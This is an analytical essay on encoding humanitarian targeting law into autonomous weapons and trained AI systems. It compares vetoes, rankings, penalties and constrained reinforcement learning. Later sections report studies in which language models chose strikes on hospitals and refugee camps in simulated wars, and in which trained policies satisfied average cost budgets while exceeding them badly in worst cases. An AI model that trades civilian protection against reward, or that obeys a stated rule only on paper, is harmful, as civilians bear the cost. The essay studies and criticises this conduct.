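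Galliott and Scholz have in mind accidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile striking a Red Cross facility. A weapon whose software can only refuse to attack may fail to recognise a red cross, and the strike then goes ahead as it would have without the software. It may also detect a red cross that isn't there and abandon a lawful attack. Neither error makes the weapon pick a new target, whereas a system that also selects targets can start an attack that nobody intended.

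The list has to be short to provide this safety. In the example, if a commander ordered option D, the weapon could carry out the order, because most of the intended victims would carry no emblem and might be nowhere near a listed site. Nothing on the list would make it refuse option A either, which is expected to cause six deaths. MinAI leaves most judgments about distinction and all judgments about proportionality to the people who choose the target, and catches some of the cases in which the scene has changed since they decided.

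Enemies could exploit a weapon that will not attack when it detects a protective symbol, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the Protocol forbids, and that a false emblem is conspicuous and easy to check with the Red Cross. They also limit refusals to protected objects that the planners did not expect, so a false emblem the planners already know about does not stop the attack. This limit makes the veto harder to abuse, but it also allows a planner's mistake about a real hospital to disable the veto.

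Altered images could also fool the software. Researchers had made a program misread stop signs as speed-limit signs by adding marks that looked like ordinary wear. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that found no such errors when the software first had to locate the sign in a wider scene, though they say the question needs more research. They want the code and training images to be public so that others can find the weaknesses. A weapon that spots most red crosses is an improvement on one that looks for none, so their case doesn't depend on perfect recognition unless commanders start to check less carefully because they rely on the weapon to block unlawful attacks.

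### Checking a mission before it starts

The governor and MinAI apply their tests while the weapon is in use. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) move much of the checking to the planning stage. They describe a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area or taking a sample. Each goal ends when the robot succeeds, fails permanently, or detects that continuing would breach a constraint. The planner decides in advance what happens next in each case.

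The separate exit for constraints lets the planner specify what the robot should do when no attack satisfies them. An engine failure may force the robot to abandon its mission, but a constraint may only require it to switch to a different goal, which the planner can set as a request for a commander's approval. Because the plan shows this default, someone can question it before the robot sets out.

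Because the chart is finite and its terms are strictly defined, a computer can check every path through it. Brutzman and colleagues report that they can prove no path lets the robot break a constraint. They argue that systems that learn from numerical rewards may come to rank a mission goal above ethical behaviour, and that the conduct of such systems is much harder to prove correct. Their criticism also applies to a weighted sum if the sum alone has to enforce the ban on attacking civilians.

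The framework records whether a vehicle can identify an imminent breach but not how it does so, and the proof assumes that this record is correct. If planners wrongly record that a drone can recognise civilians, the proof still holds, but the drone may still attack them. Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities. Their method can show that a robot will obey a limit of two expected deaths, but it supplies neither the limit nor the forecast of deaths.

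### The objection that rules miss context

Sparrow objects that the ethical governor treats ethics as a system of clear rules with a clear order of precedence. Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on circumstances that no list foresees. In many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and a badly wounded soldier who has had no chance to surrender can look exactly like one lying in ambush. The cemetery scenario shows the reverse error. The written rule protected cultural property from attack, but the logical formula encoding it blocked any attack near such property, and so also protected the soldiers at the funeral, which the written rule did not.

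Sparrow doubts that any computer short of human-level general intelligence could make these judgements. That doubt carries less weight now, because today's AI models interpret scenes and instructions far better than the programs Sparrow was criticising. But if one of these models decides from context whether a test applies, the veto is only as reliable as the model's judgement, and a proof about the mission chart gives little assurance about what the weapon will do.

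Schieman attributes the difficulty to the law itself. Legal rules range from very specific to very abstract, and they use terms such as "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. They also have to be read together. Lawyers treat a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, for example, which a reader could not learn from the sentence alone. Rules can also conflict. In Schieman's example, the Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, yet rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked ones that appeared to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A weapon that identifies medical vehicles only by the red cross would not detect wounded people in an unmarked van.

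One reply, from Galliott and Scholz, is to encode only the rules that need little interpretation and leave the rest to people. This works for those rules but does not cover the unmarked van. Arkin replies that soldiers misread context too, so a machine need only do better than they do. That is a fair standard for comparing errors, but only trials in realistic conditions could show whether a particular weapon meets it. Meeting it would not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do.

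Another reply is that explicit rules are unnecessary. Commanders need a machine whose conduct complies with the law, and a program trained on many examples of lawful attacks might comply without containing any legal rule. Schieman has some sympathy for this but thinks such a program would never learn that targeting civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn that targeting civilians is illegal other things being equal, and because nobody can fully inspect what it has learned, nobody could be sure which other things might lead it to allow such an attack. This is a good reason to write the ban as an explicit veto. But the weapon would still need a trained program to decide who in the camera image is a civilian. If that classifier has learned to treat men near a checkpoint as fighters, the veto will not block an attack on them.

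## Civilian protection as a first priority in a ranking

A ranking always puts one option first, even when all of them are terrible, whereas a veto can remove every option, so its designer has to supply a default.

Lexical priority is a ranking in which the second aim only breaks ties on the first. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits the term to the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in 1971 for a way of reconciling competing principles of justice. Smith defines one moral requirement as having lexical priority over another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second. The usual illustration is a choice between killing one innocent person and giving mild headaches to a crowd. Someone who gives life lexical priority must choose the headaches, however large the crowd.

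To encode the ban on attacking civilians, a system could first rank options by whether they are aimed at civilians, then compare military advantage only among options that tie. In the invented example, A, B, C and holding fire all tie, while D comes last whatever its score. If the list contains any other option, neither the ranking nor a veto returns D. But if a programmer forgets to include holding fire and D is the only attack available, the ranking returns D, whereas the veto returns nothing. A ranking also becomes harder to apply when the system has only a probability that its target is a civilian.

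A ranking is useful when every option is bad but one must be chosen. Suppose a bomb already in the air has to come down in one of three places, with 4, 9 and 30 expected deaths. A hard limit of two expected deaths rules out all three, while a ranking by expected deaths selects the place with 4. A designer might therefore use a hard limit to decide whether to launch a weapon and a ranking to decide what to do with it if something goes wrong afterwards.

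### Harm first or advantage first

With D removed, the designer can rank the lawful options by expected civilian deaths and use advantage to break ties. Holding fire has no expected deaths, so it comes first, followed by C, B and A. Holding fire would come first on almost any list, because an attack can tie with it only if the attack's expected deaths are exactly zero. Even an attack on an enemy headquarters with 0.001 expected deaths would rank below it. The law of targeting accepts some incidental harm, so it does not require this ranking.

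Putting harm first also does not enforce the ban on attacking civilians, so the separate test of the target is still necessary. If D were still on the list, it would rank above A, because it has three expected deaths and A has six.

If advantage comes first, the rule returns A, which has 10 points to B's 9. Expected deaths now matter only between attacks with equal scores, so the four lives that B would spare do not affect the choice. The rule would return A even if A had 600 expected deaths.

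### Why one score cannot reproduce the ranking

On the four lawful options, a weighted sum can produce both orders. Any weight above 15 puts holding fire first, then C, B and A, and any positive weight below 0.25 reverses the order. But the weights that produce each order depend on the options being compared. If a new attack offers 10 points with 0.01 expected deaths, ranking harm first still puts holding fire above it, but the weighted sum does so only if the weight exceeds 1,000. At 0.001 expected deaths, it must exceed 10,000. No finite weight is high enough for every possible attack.

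In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no formula, however elaborate, can turn a lexical ranking into a single real-valued score if both quantities vary continuously. Suppose there were such a score, with higher numbers for better options under the harm-first ranking. Take two attacks with the same expected deaths, one worth 1 point of advantage and the other worth 2. The attack worth 2 must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. There is such a gap for every possible level of expected deaths, and the gaps cannot overlap, because both attacks at a lower level of deaths must outscore both attacks at a higher level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of expected deaths would have a fraction of its own. But there are more levels than fractions, because the levels vary continuously and a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real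 number. The score therefore cannot exist.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a programmer can get around the theorem. If the system rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth and advantage runs from 0 to 10, any weight above 100 on deaths reproduces the harm-first ranking exactly. The ranking can fail if either condition changes. If the weight is 101 and an analyst later gives some attack 30 points for advantage, that attack will score higher than holding fire despite 0.1 expected deaths. It is safer to store deaths and advantage as separate numbers and compare deaths first, then advantage, but a designer who trains a system on a single reward can't do this.

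Smith describes another way to imitate lexical priority with finite numbers. If the first headache counts as 1 unit of harm, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, and a death that counts as 2 outweighs any number of headaches. Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. For targeting, the designer would make each further point of advantage count for less, so that no total advantage could outweigh a death. The tenth radar would then be worth almost nothing, even if it mattered as much as the first. The method also fails if deaths are counted in fractions, because a small enough fraction of a death counts for less than a single radar.

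### A margin for ties

When scores can take any value, exact ties are rare, so the second aim hardly ever affects the choice. A designer can change this with a tolerance, a margin within which two options count as tied. With a tolerance of 1 on advantage, A and B tie at 10 and 9, C scores too low to tie with them, and the rule returns B because it has fewer expected deaths than A.

A tolerance also makes the harm-first ranking less extreme. Suppose options tie on harm if their expected deaths are within two of the lowest figure on the list. B, C and holding fire then tie, and B ranks first because it has the most advantage. Since holding fire always has zero expected deaths, this rule is equivalent to vetoing attacks with more than two expected deaths and then choosing the remaining option with the most advantage.

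Somebody has to choose a tolerance, as with a weight, but the two work differently. With a tolerance of 1 on advantage, the system will give up a whole point to spare a hundredth of an expected death, but will not give up 1.1 points to spare fifty people.

### The choice between similar objectives

Article 57(3) of the Protocol ranks military advantage first, but with a tolerance. When several objectives offer "a similar military advantage", the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The Protocol does not specify how close two advantages must be to count as similar. If 9 is similar to 10, and A and B serve the same military purpose, the article requires the attacker to choose B because it endangers civilians less.

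*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) traces the rule to draft rules of 1956. The drafters apparently saw it more as a recommendation than a strict duty, but Quéguiner argues that it is binding under the Protocol. If an attacker could cut off an enemy's telephones by hitting either an exchange or transmission lines far from any town, and the military advantage was similar, the attacker would have to hit the lines.

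The United States has long denied that this rule binds states outside the Protocol. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* criticises the 2015 edition of the Department of Defense's law of war manual for taking that position. In its example, an army moves weapons to the front along a road through a crowded city and then a road through empty countryside. Destroying either road would stop the weapons, but attacking the city road would kill at least ten civilians and attacking the country road would kill none. If ten deaths would not be excessive, the 2015 manual allowed the attacker to choose either road, even by tossing a coin. The essay points out that the same manual required commanders to choose the less dangerous weapon when it offered the same advantage. It lists seven countries whose manuals accept the rule on targets, including Australia, France and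 the United Kingdom. The only support it finds in the US manual for the contrary view is a US Army statement from 1991.

When two roads offer equal advantage, a program that only maximises advantage will return whichever comes first on its list, which is as arbitrary as a coin toss. Adding expected deaths as a tie-breaker fixes this without giving up any advantage.

In 2016 the department added a tie-breaker to the manual. Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual and the Precaution of Military Objective Selection* quotes the new passage, which tells commanders to choose the object that endangers civilians least, "provided that all other factors are equal". The essay takes the condition literally, so that a difference in risk to friendly forces or in the use of combat power is enough to switch the rule off. This amounts to a tolerance of zero. One point of advantage between A and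 B would leave the attacker free to choose A, provided its six expected deaths were not excessive. (The Department of Defense has since updated the manual again.)

How often the rule applies therefore depends on the tolerance. The manual's example is a railway that an attacker can disable either at a station near civilians or along the lines outside town. Just Security says that cutting the lines might take more flights and ammunition, expose the crews to more enemy fire and do less thorough damage. The two attacks would then not be equal, and the essay suggests that Article 57(3) may impose heavy duties to gather and analyse intelligence for a situation that rarely arises. That is a good objection to a rule about exact ties, but it is weaker against the Protocol's wording, because two attacks can offer a similar advantage even if one takes a few more flights.

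In each of these examples, the alternatives serve the same purpose, such as cutting a railway or stopping supplies. A scoring program might give a radar 10 points and a bridge 9 and treat them as similar, although destroying the bridge would do nothing to blind the enemy's air defences. If "similar" refers to the kind of advantage as well as the amount, the program has to record the purpose of each attack.

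### When similarity does not carry over

With three or more options, tolerances can make the ranking circular. Suppose the tolerance is 1 point, A has an advantage of 10 and B has 9, and the system finds another lawful attack, E, with 8 points and 0.5 expected deaths. B beats A because they tie on advantage and B has fewer expected deaths. E beats B for the same reason. But A beats E because a gap of two points is too large for a tie.

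A program that compares two attacks at a time and keeps the winner can therefore return any of the three:

| First comparison | Winner | Then compared with | Returned | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | E | E | 0.5 |
| B and E | E | A | A | 6 |
| A and E | A | B | B | 2 |

The attacks are the same in every row. The order in which a sensor happened to detect the targets could decide whether the program chose the attack with 0.5 expected deaths or the one with 6. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write Article 57(3) as a formula for two targets at a time, so a programmer who used it on a longer list would have to deal with this problem.

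One solution is to measure the tolerance from the highest advantage on the list. The program finds the best score, 10, keeps every attack within one point of it, and returns the one with the fewest expected deaths, which is B regardless of the order of the list. However, the choice between B and E now depends on A, a more harmful attack that the program does not select. If A's target drives away, the best score falls to 9, E comes within the tolerance, and the program switches from B to E, reducing expected deaths from 2 to 0.5.

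The designer could avoid this by sorting scores into fixed bands, for example 7 up to 9 and 9 up to 11, and treating all scores within a band as tied. The order of comparison would then not matter, and removing A would not change the choice between B and E. But scores of 8.9 and 9.1 would count as different, while 9.1 and 10.9 would count as similar, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "similar". Each method has a drawback, and Article 57(3) doesn't specify which to use. A designer who picks one should at least ensure that the result does not depend on the order of the list.

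### Minimising harm within practical limits

Article 57(3) covers the choice of target, while Article 57(2)(a)(ii) covers how to attack it and requires "all feasible precautions" to minimise incidental harm. Under this second duty, the attacker identifies the feasible ways of carrying out the attack and chooses the least harmful, so minimising harm is the first priority only among feasible options.

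Quéguiner argues that the duty can cover much more than accurate bombing in populated areas, and gives examples. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries when the workers were away, though mostly to protect their compatriots, and they took no such care elsewhere. In 2003, US forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition commanders decided against landing at Kuwait City partly because urban fighting does so much harm to civilians. Pilots in that war were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses.

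The duty also affects the choice of weapon. Many lawyers hold that an attacker may use any lawful weapon as long as the harm is proportionate. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that states must use the precise weapons they have when this is practically possible, though they need not buy the most precise ones on the market. One objection is that the duty would demand more of rich armies than of poor ones. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on what each side can do.

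### Whether "feasible" hides a trade-off

If "feasible" only meant "possible", minimising harm would be a strict priority. Suppose there are four ways of carrying out attack B:

| Way of carrying out B | Advantage score | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 9 | 2 |
| At night | 9 | 1 |
| At night, with a small warhead | 7 | 0.5 |
| At night, with the smallest warhead | 2 | 0.4 |

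All four options are physically possible, so a strict reading would require the smallest warhead. Compared with the small warhead, it gives up five points of advantage to reduce expected deaths by 0.1. At the other extreme, an army might regard any precaution that reduces its advantage as infeasible, and would then attack at night with its usual warhead. An intermediate reading would require the attacker to reduce harm as far as possible while still achieving the purpose of the attack. If that purpose took at least six points of advantage, this reading would require the small warhead.

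The bridge attacks count against the reading that no precaution may require any military sacrifice. Quéguiner notes that attacking lengthwise tended to damage the middle of the bridge, which was easier to repair. The pilots accepted less lasting damage to protect the houses, and Quéguiner presents this as an application of the duty.

The strict reading does not fit the accepted definition of "feasible" either. *The Principle of Proportionality*, by Geiss, quotes the definition from treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, which describe feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it declared that feasibility depended on all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. According to Quéguiner, this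 seemed to allow armies to put their own interests first, and the United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations when it ratified.

A limit of this kind involves a trade-off if changing the number of people a precaution would spare can change the outcome. Suppose the smallest warhead would prevent fifty deaths instead of a tenth of a death. On the intermediate reading, it would still be infeasible, because 2 points are not enough to achieve the purpose. On the treaty definition, fifty lives are a humanitarian consideration and could make the precaution obligatory, or lead the commander to call off the attack as disproportionate. The 2015 US manual is more explicit, listing the likelihood and degree of humanitarian benefit among the relevant circumstances, alongside the effect on the mission, the risk to the attacker's own forces and the time, resources or money required. Kwik and colleagues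 also accept that a commander may choose a more reasonable option when a precaution would sacrifice too much advantage. Judging whether a precaution is "feasible" therefore involves an implicit trade-off, at least when the precaution has some drawback for the attacker.

That need not make it a weighted sum. Lawyers who work on everyday risks have had a similar dispute, in which Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, defends the safety and feasibility standards in US federal law. These standards allow trade-offs but give avoiding harm priority over ordinary goods. Keating presents them as a third possibility, arguing that both sides often wrongly assume there are only two: the law either forbids trading safety for anything, which would mean banning driving and cycling, or adds up all costs and benefits and chooses the largest net gain.

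Keating discusses a 1940 New Hampshire case in which a power line snapped in a storm and touched a telephone wire, and the noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the company should have insulated the line or hung a basket under it. The court disagreed because either measure would have tended to keep a fallen line live, which could electrocute pedestrians. Another scholar read this as cost-benefit analysis. Keating replies that the court compared dangers only with other dangers and chose the safest course, without asking which course was most beneficial overall. Some precautions in targeting work the same way. Attacking at night may spare people in the street but endanger people asleep in the next building. If the military advantage is the same by day or night, the commander can choose the safer time without deciding how much military advantage a life is worth.

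The comparison with Keating's standards becomes weaker when a precaution reduces the attacker's advantage. The treaty definition lists both humanitarian and military considerations and gives neither priority. A designer who encodes the duty therefore has to decide how much advantage an attacker must give up before a precaution stops being feasible, and whether that amount rises with the number of people the precaution would spare. In the table, requiring the small warhead gives up two points of advantage to reduce expected deaths by 0.5. A weighted sum that compared only these four ways of attacking would also select the small warhead at any weight between 4 and 50.

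## When a limit is turned into a cost

Most optimisation programs, and most methods for training AI systems, maximise a single number. A designer who uses one may want to put the ban on attacking civilians into that number too, by subtracting a large penalty, K, from every attack aimed at civilians:

U = advantage − w × expected civilian deaths − K (only if the attack is aimed at civilians)

With w = 1, option D scores 14 − 3 = 11 before the penalty, and B, the best lawful attack, scores 7. Any penalty K above 4 therefore puts B ahead of D. At K = 5 the formula returns B, the same result as applying a veto and then the weighted sum.

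The match depends on D's numbers. If analysts gave D a score of 1,000, K would have to exceed 990, while the veto would need no change. The designer can guarantee the match only by capping the scores. Holding fire always scores 0, so if advantage is capped at 20 points, any K above 20 ranks every attack on civilians below holding fire.

A finite penalty works only while the points at stake are bounded, and a designer can remove that bound without noticing. A system that plans several attacks together adds up their scores. If D would also add one point to each of the next 30 attacks, a plan that includes D gains another 30 points but incurs the penalty only once. A K of 21 would then be too small, even though no single attack exceeds the cap.

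Nallur describes an early robot that used penalties of three sizes to imitate a ranking. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) programmed it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put not harming people first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. Every few seconds, software predicted the results of the robot's current plan and interrupted the plan if necessary. Any breach received a large negative utility, the largest for the first law and the smallest for the third. Such a robot follows the order of the laws only if the penalty for harming someone exceeds everything the robot could gain or avoid by doing so.

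### The shadow price of a limit

A designer can also try to replace a limit on expected deaths with a weight. Suppose a crew can set a weapon's charge to any size, and a larger charge does more damage to the target and kills more bystanders. Let the advantage be 6√h points, where h is the number of expected deaths. Under a limit of four expected deaths, the crew uses the charge that reaches the limit exactly and gains 12 points. Loosening the limit to 4.1 would add about 0.15 points, a rate of 1.5 points per expected death. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit, and mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier.

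If the designer drops the limit and sets w = 1.5, the weighted sum is 6√h − 1.5h, which is highest at h = 4. The weight therefore selects the same charge as the limit, but only for this target. For a target worth twice as much, with an advantage of 12√h, the limit still holds the crew to four expected deaths, while the weighted sum with w = 1.5 selects a charge with 16 expected deaths. The shadow price has risen to 3, and the designer has to know the limit to work that out.

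The method also relies on each further death bringing less advantage than the one before, but separate options need not follow that pattern. If a lawful attack, F, with 9.2 points and four expected deaths, is added to A, B, C and holding fire, a limit of four deaths removes A and leaves F with the highest advantage. But no weight gives F the highest weighted sum, because F beats A only if w is above 0.4 and beats B only if w is below 0.1. As w rises past 0.25, the choice switches from A, with six expected deaths, to B, with two. F has no shadow price for the same reason that no weight could select B while D was on the list.

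The ban on attacking civilians is easier to imitate with a penalty because it allows no such attacks. On any finite list of options, a large enough penalty will rank every such attack below holding fire without changing the order of the lawful options. A limit of four deaths is harder to imitate because it permits some harm, and a weight large enough to exclude A may also rule out F.

### Restating a constraint as a ranking of outcomes

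Philosophers have long debated a more general version of this idea. Under act-consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is, so the theory seems incompatible with side constraints, which forbid some acts even when they would lead to better outcomes. "Consequentializing" is an attempt to remove this conflict by changing how outcomes are ranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new ranking must yield, in every possible world, the same or nearly the same verdicts as the original theory that contained the constraint.

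In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore explains how to restate a moral theory as a consequentialist one. Whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right becomes relevant to how good the outcome is. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory. James Dreier uses the name Extensional Equivalence Thesis for a similar claim, that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act.

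A consequentializer can change the ranking for the machine that would strike the fighters' families to prevent attacks on three villages. If the new ranking makes one attack by the machine worse than three by other people, the machine does not strike, as a side constraint would require.

That change does not cover every case. Suppose a fault will make the machine attack civilians twice tomorrow unless it attacks civilians once today. If each of its own attacks carries a penalty of K, attacking today adds K and waiting adds 2K, so the machine attacks today. A veto on today's attack would block it. To match the veto, the ranking must also count an attack now as worse than two later ones. A ranking can do this only by taking account of who acts and when, which a side constraint does directly.

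Portmore accepts rankings of this kind. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, he argues that act-consequentialism accommodates constraints more plausibly than the side-constraint framework does.

Brown replies in *Consequentialize This* that some moral views cannot be restated as a ranking of outcomes. One obvious candidate is a view on which every available act can be wrong, because a ranking cannot reproduce that verdict, although a veto can.

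Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, objects that consequentializing gives up what made consequentialism attractive. The consequentializer explains the ban on killing one person to save five by ranking killing as worse than letting die. But Muñoz argues that consequentialism's appeal comes from an outcome-based view of action, which leaves no room for that distinction. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks whether philosophers should restate a theory in this way matters more than whether they can.

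A designer can accept the equivalence thesis and still have a reason to write a veto. Under the thesis, a suitable ranking exists, but it may be very complicated, and a single penalty may not produce it. The philosophers also require agreement in every possible world, but a programmer can check a penalty only against the situations somebody thought to include.

### Training a system under a limit on average harm

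In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Engineers who want to limit harm often add a second number, a cost, and describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) sets out the usual form. At each step, the program takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state with a certain probability, and receives a reward and perhaps a cost. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward per episode, or complete run, among those whose average cost per episode is at most a budget, d.

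Many methods solve this problem by searching for the shadow price during training. They maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and average cost.
2. If the average cost is above d, raise λ. If it is below d, lower λ, but never below 0.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
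4. Start again with the new policy and the new λ.

*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, contrasts a self-adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty. With a fixed penalty, the balance between reward and cost depends on a hand-picked weight, and a high-reward run can remain attractive even when it exceeds the budget. A self-adjusting multiplier reduces the guesswork in setting that weight.

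The options A, B, C, F and holding fire show what such training can lead to. In this example, the budget is an average of four expected deaths per attack, and λ starts at 0 and changes in each round by 0.05 for every death above or below the budget.

| Round | λ | Attack with the highest score | Expected deaths | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | A | 6 | +0.1 |
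| 3 | 0.2 | A | 6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | B | 2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | A | 6 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | B | 2 | −0.1 |

From the third round on, the program alternates between A and B. Its attacks average 9.5 points of advantage and four expected deaths, which satisfies the budget. If a veto ruled out every attack with more than four expected deaths, the program would choose F every time and average 9.2 points. The trained program gains the extra 0.3 points by exceeding four expected deaths in every second attack.

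A real program would adjust its policy more gradually, but the step size does not cause the mixture. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the best policy in a constrained decision process may have to choose its actions at random. Here the best policy would choose between A and B by coin toss.

The gap between the average and the worst case can be much larger. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. Similarly, a limit of two deaths per attack on average would permit 99 attacks that kill nobody and one that kills 200 people. The law judges each attack separately, so the other 99 attacks would not make the one that kills 200 people lawful.

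Tetteh and Fleming also measured this gap in simulated robots that steer past hazards. They tested five standard training methods on three tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of each policy's episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of method and task they report, the policy's average cost over all episodes also exceeded the budget. In the ninth, the overall average was 19, but the worst tenth averaged 139. That policy also earned little reward, about 3 compared with roughly 25 for the best methods on the same task.

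One remedy is to limit the worst cases instead of the average. *SteinGate* (2026) considers functions that approximate the probability of exceeding a threshold or that penalise the worst runs much more heavily. When Tetteh and Fleming tried stricter and tail-sensitive constraints on one of the navigation tasks, the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of runs came within the budget. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst tenth without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the system can often find runs that are both safe and successful. A limit on the average of the worst tenth still allows some runs to exceed it.

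*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adjusting, and warns against confusing these methods with a hard safety filter. For a weapon, engineers could confine the early violations to a simulator, but the finished policy would still contain a trade-off.

### Lexicographic training and filters that block actions

Reinforcement learning can also use a ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues give each outcome two numbers, one for safety and one for reward, and rank safety first, which makes the objective lexicographic. They describe a robot that has to reach a target on the far side of a dangerous area. If time spent in the area is only penalized, the robot may cut through it. It may do the same under a constraint that permits a little danger. Under a lexicographic objective, or a constraint that permits no danger,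 it goes around.

No single score can express this priority, just as none can express the harm-first ranking of attacks. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, the lexicographic version always has a best policy that needs no randomness, unlike a constrained process.

They concede that situations in which aims cannot be traded off may be uncommon. Incidental harm can be traded off against other aims, since a policy that strictly minimised expected deaths would hardly ever attack. A practical system may therefore use a looser ranking. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on recorded data, so the machine doesn't have to make dangerous mistakes to learn. Each training step adjusts the policy first to reduce cost and then to increase reward.

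Because the second adjustment can undo the first, Yang and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier that penalises cost during the reward phase. Their formal definition also accepts any policy whose average cost stays within a budget, then selects the one with the highest reward. The method therefore puts safety first only until the average cost is within the budget. If an engineer trained a weapon this way and recorded attacks on civilians as a cost, the weapon could still attack civilians, even though the method is called "lexicographic".

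A filter blocks actions instead of assigning them a cost. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as a system that restricts the agent's actions during and after learning, and traces the method to 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield is a veto with the same basic structure as Arkin's ethical governor, so no amount of reward can override it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the procedure in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. The software builds a model of the world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and hides any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent quickly learned to earn a high reward and had few accidents. Without this shield, an agent also reached a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

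Some accidents remained with the shield because the test tolerated a small risk. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that shields prevent all violations in theory but need extra knowledge, such as a model of how the world behaves, a list of safe states or a human supervisor. That knowledge is available in a grid world but not on a battlefield. The survey also suggests using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the policy learns to be safe. For the ban on attacking civilians, this would replace a veto with whatever the policy had learned.

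### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise the same issue less visibly, because nobody writes out their decision rule. Armed forces have begun to try them in planning. The US programme Thunderforge, for example, uses them to draft plans and test courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets such models would select.

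Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six fictional countries over 14 one-day turns. The story stayed the same, but the setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge and a power station.

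| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so civilian strikes were a small share of actions even for LLaMA-3.1. A veto would have prevented every civilian strike. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which are not unlawful in themselves because a bridge or a power station can be a military objective.

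The models chose civilian targets more often as the war went on. An average of 2.5 per cent of simulations included a civilian strike per turn in the first four turns, compared with 25.3 per cent in the last five. The rise would be expected if the models treated harm to civilians as a cost that the growing stakes could outweigh, but it could also have happened because they imitated the escalation in the story so far or lost track of their original aims.

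The experiment has other limitations. The published prompts include an instruction to treat decisions as if they affected real lives, but no rule of the law of targeting. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall did not compare the models with human players. He took the casualty figure for each type of target from only three past attacks, chosen because they killed many people, so the figures can be used to compare models but not to predict deaths. All three models are now old, and none had special training for military use.

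### What a written rule amounts to in a trained model

Someone could respond to these results by adding "never attack civilians" to the prompt. A program with a veto would implement that rule as a line of code that deletes options. A language model would process it as more text, which changes how likely the model is to produce each possible answer, but no separate step removes the forbidden ones. How strongly the added sentence affects the result has to be tested.

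A model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still not follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about what restricts an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer names proportionality and precautions. GPT-4o averaged 95.4 per cent correct across topics, yet it chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

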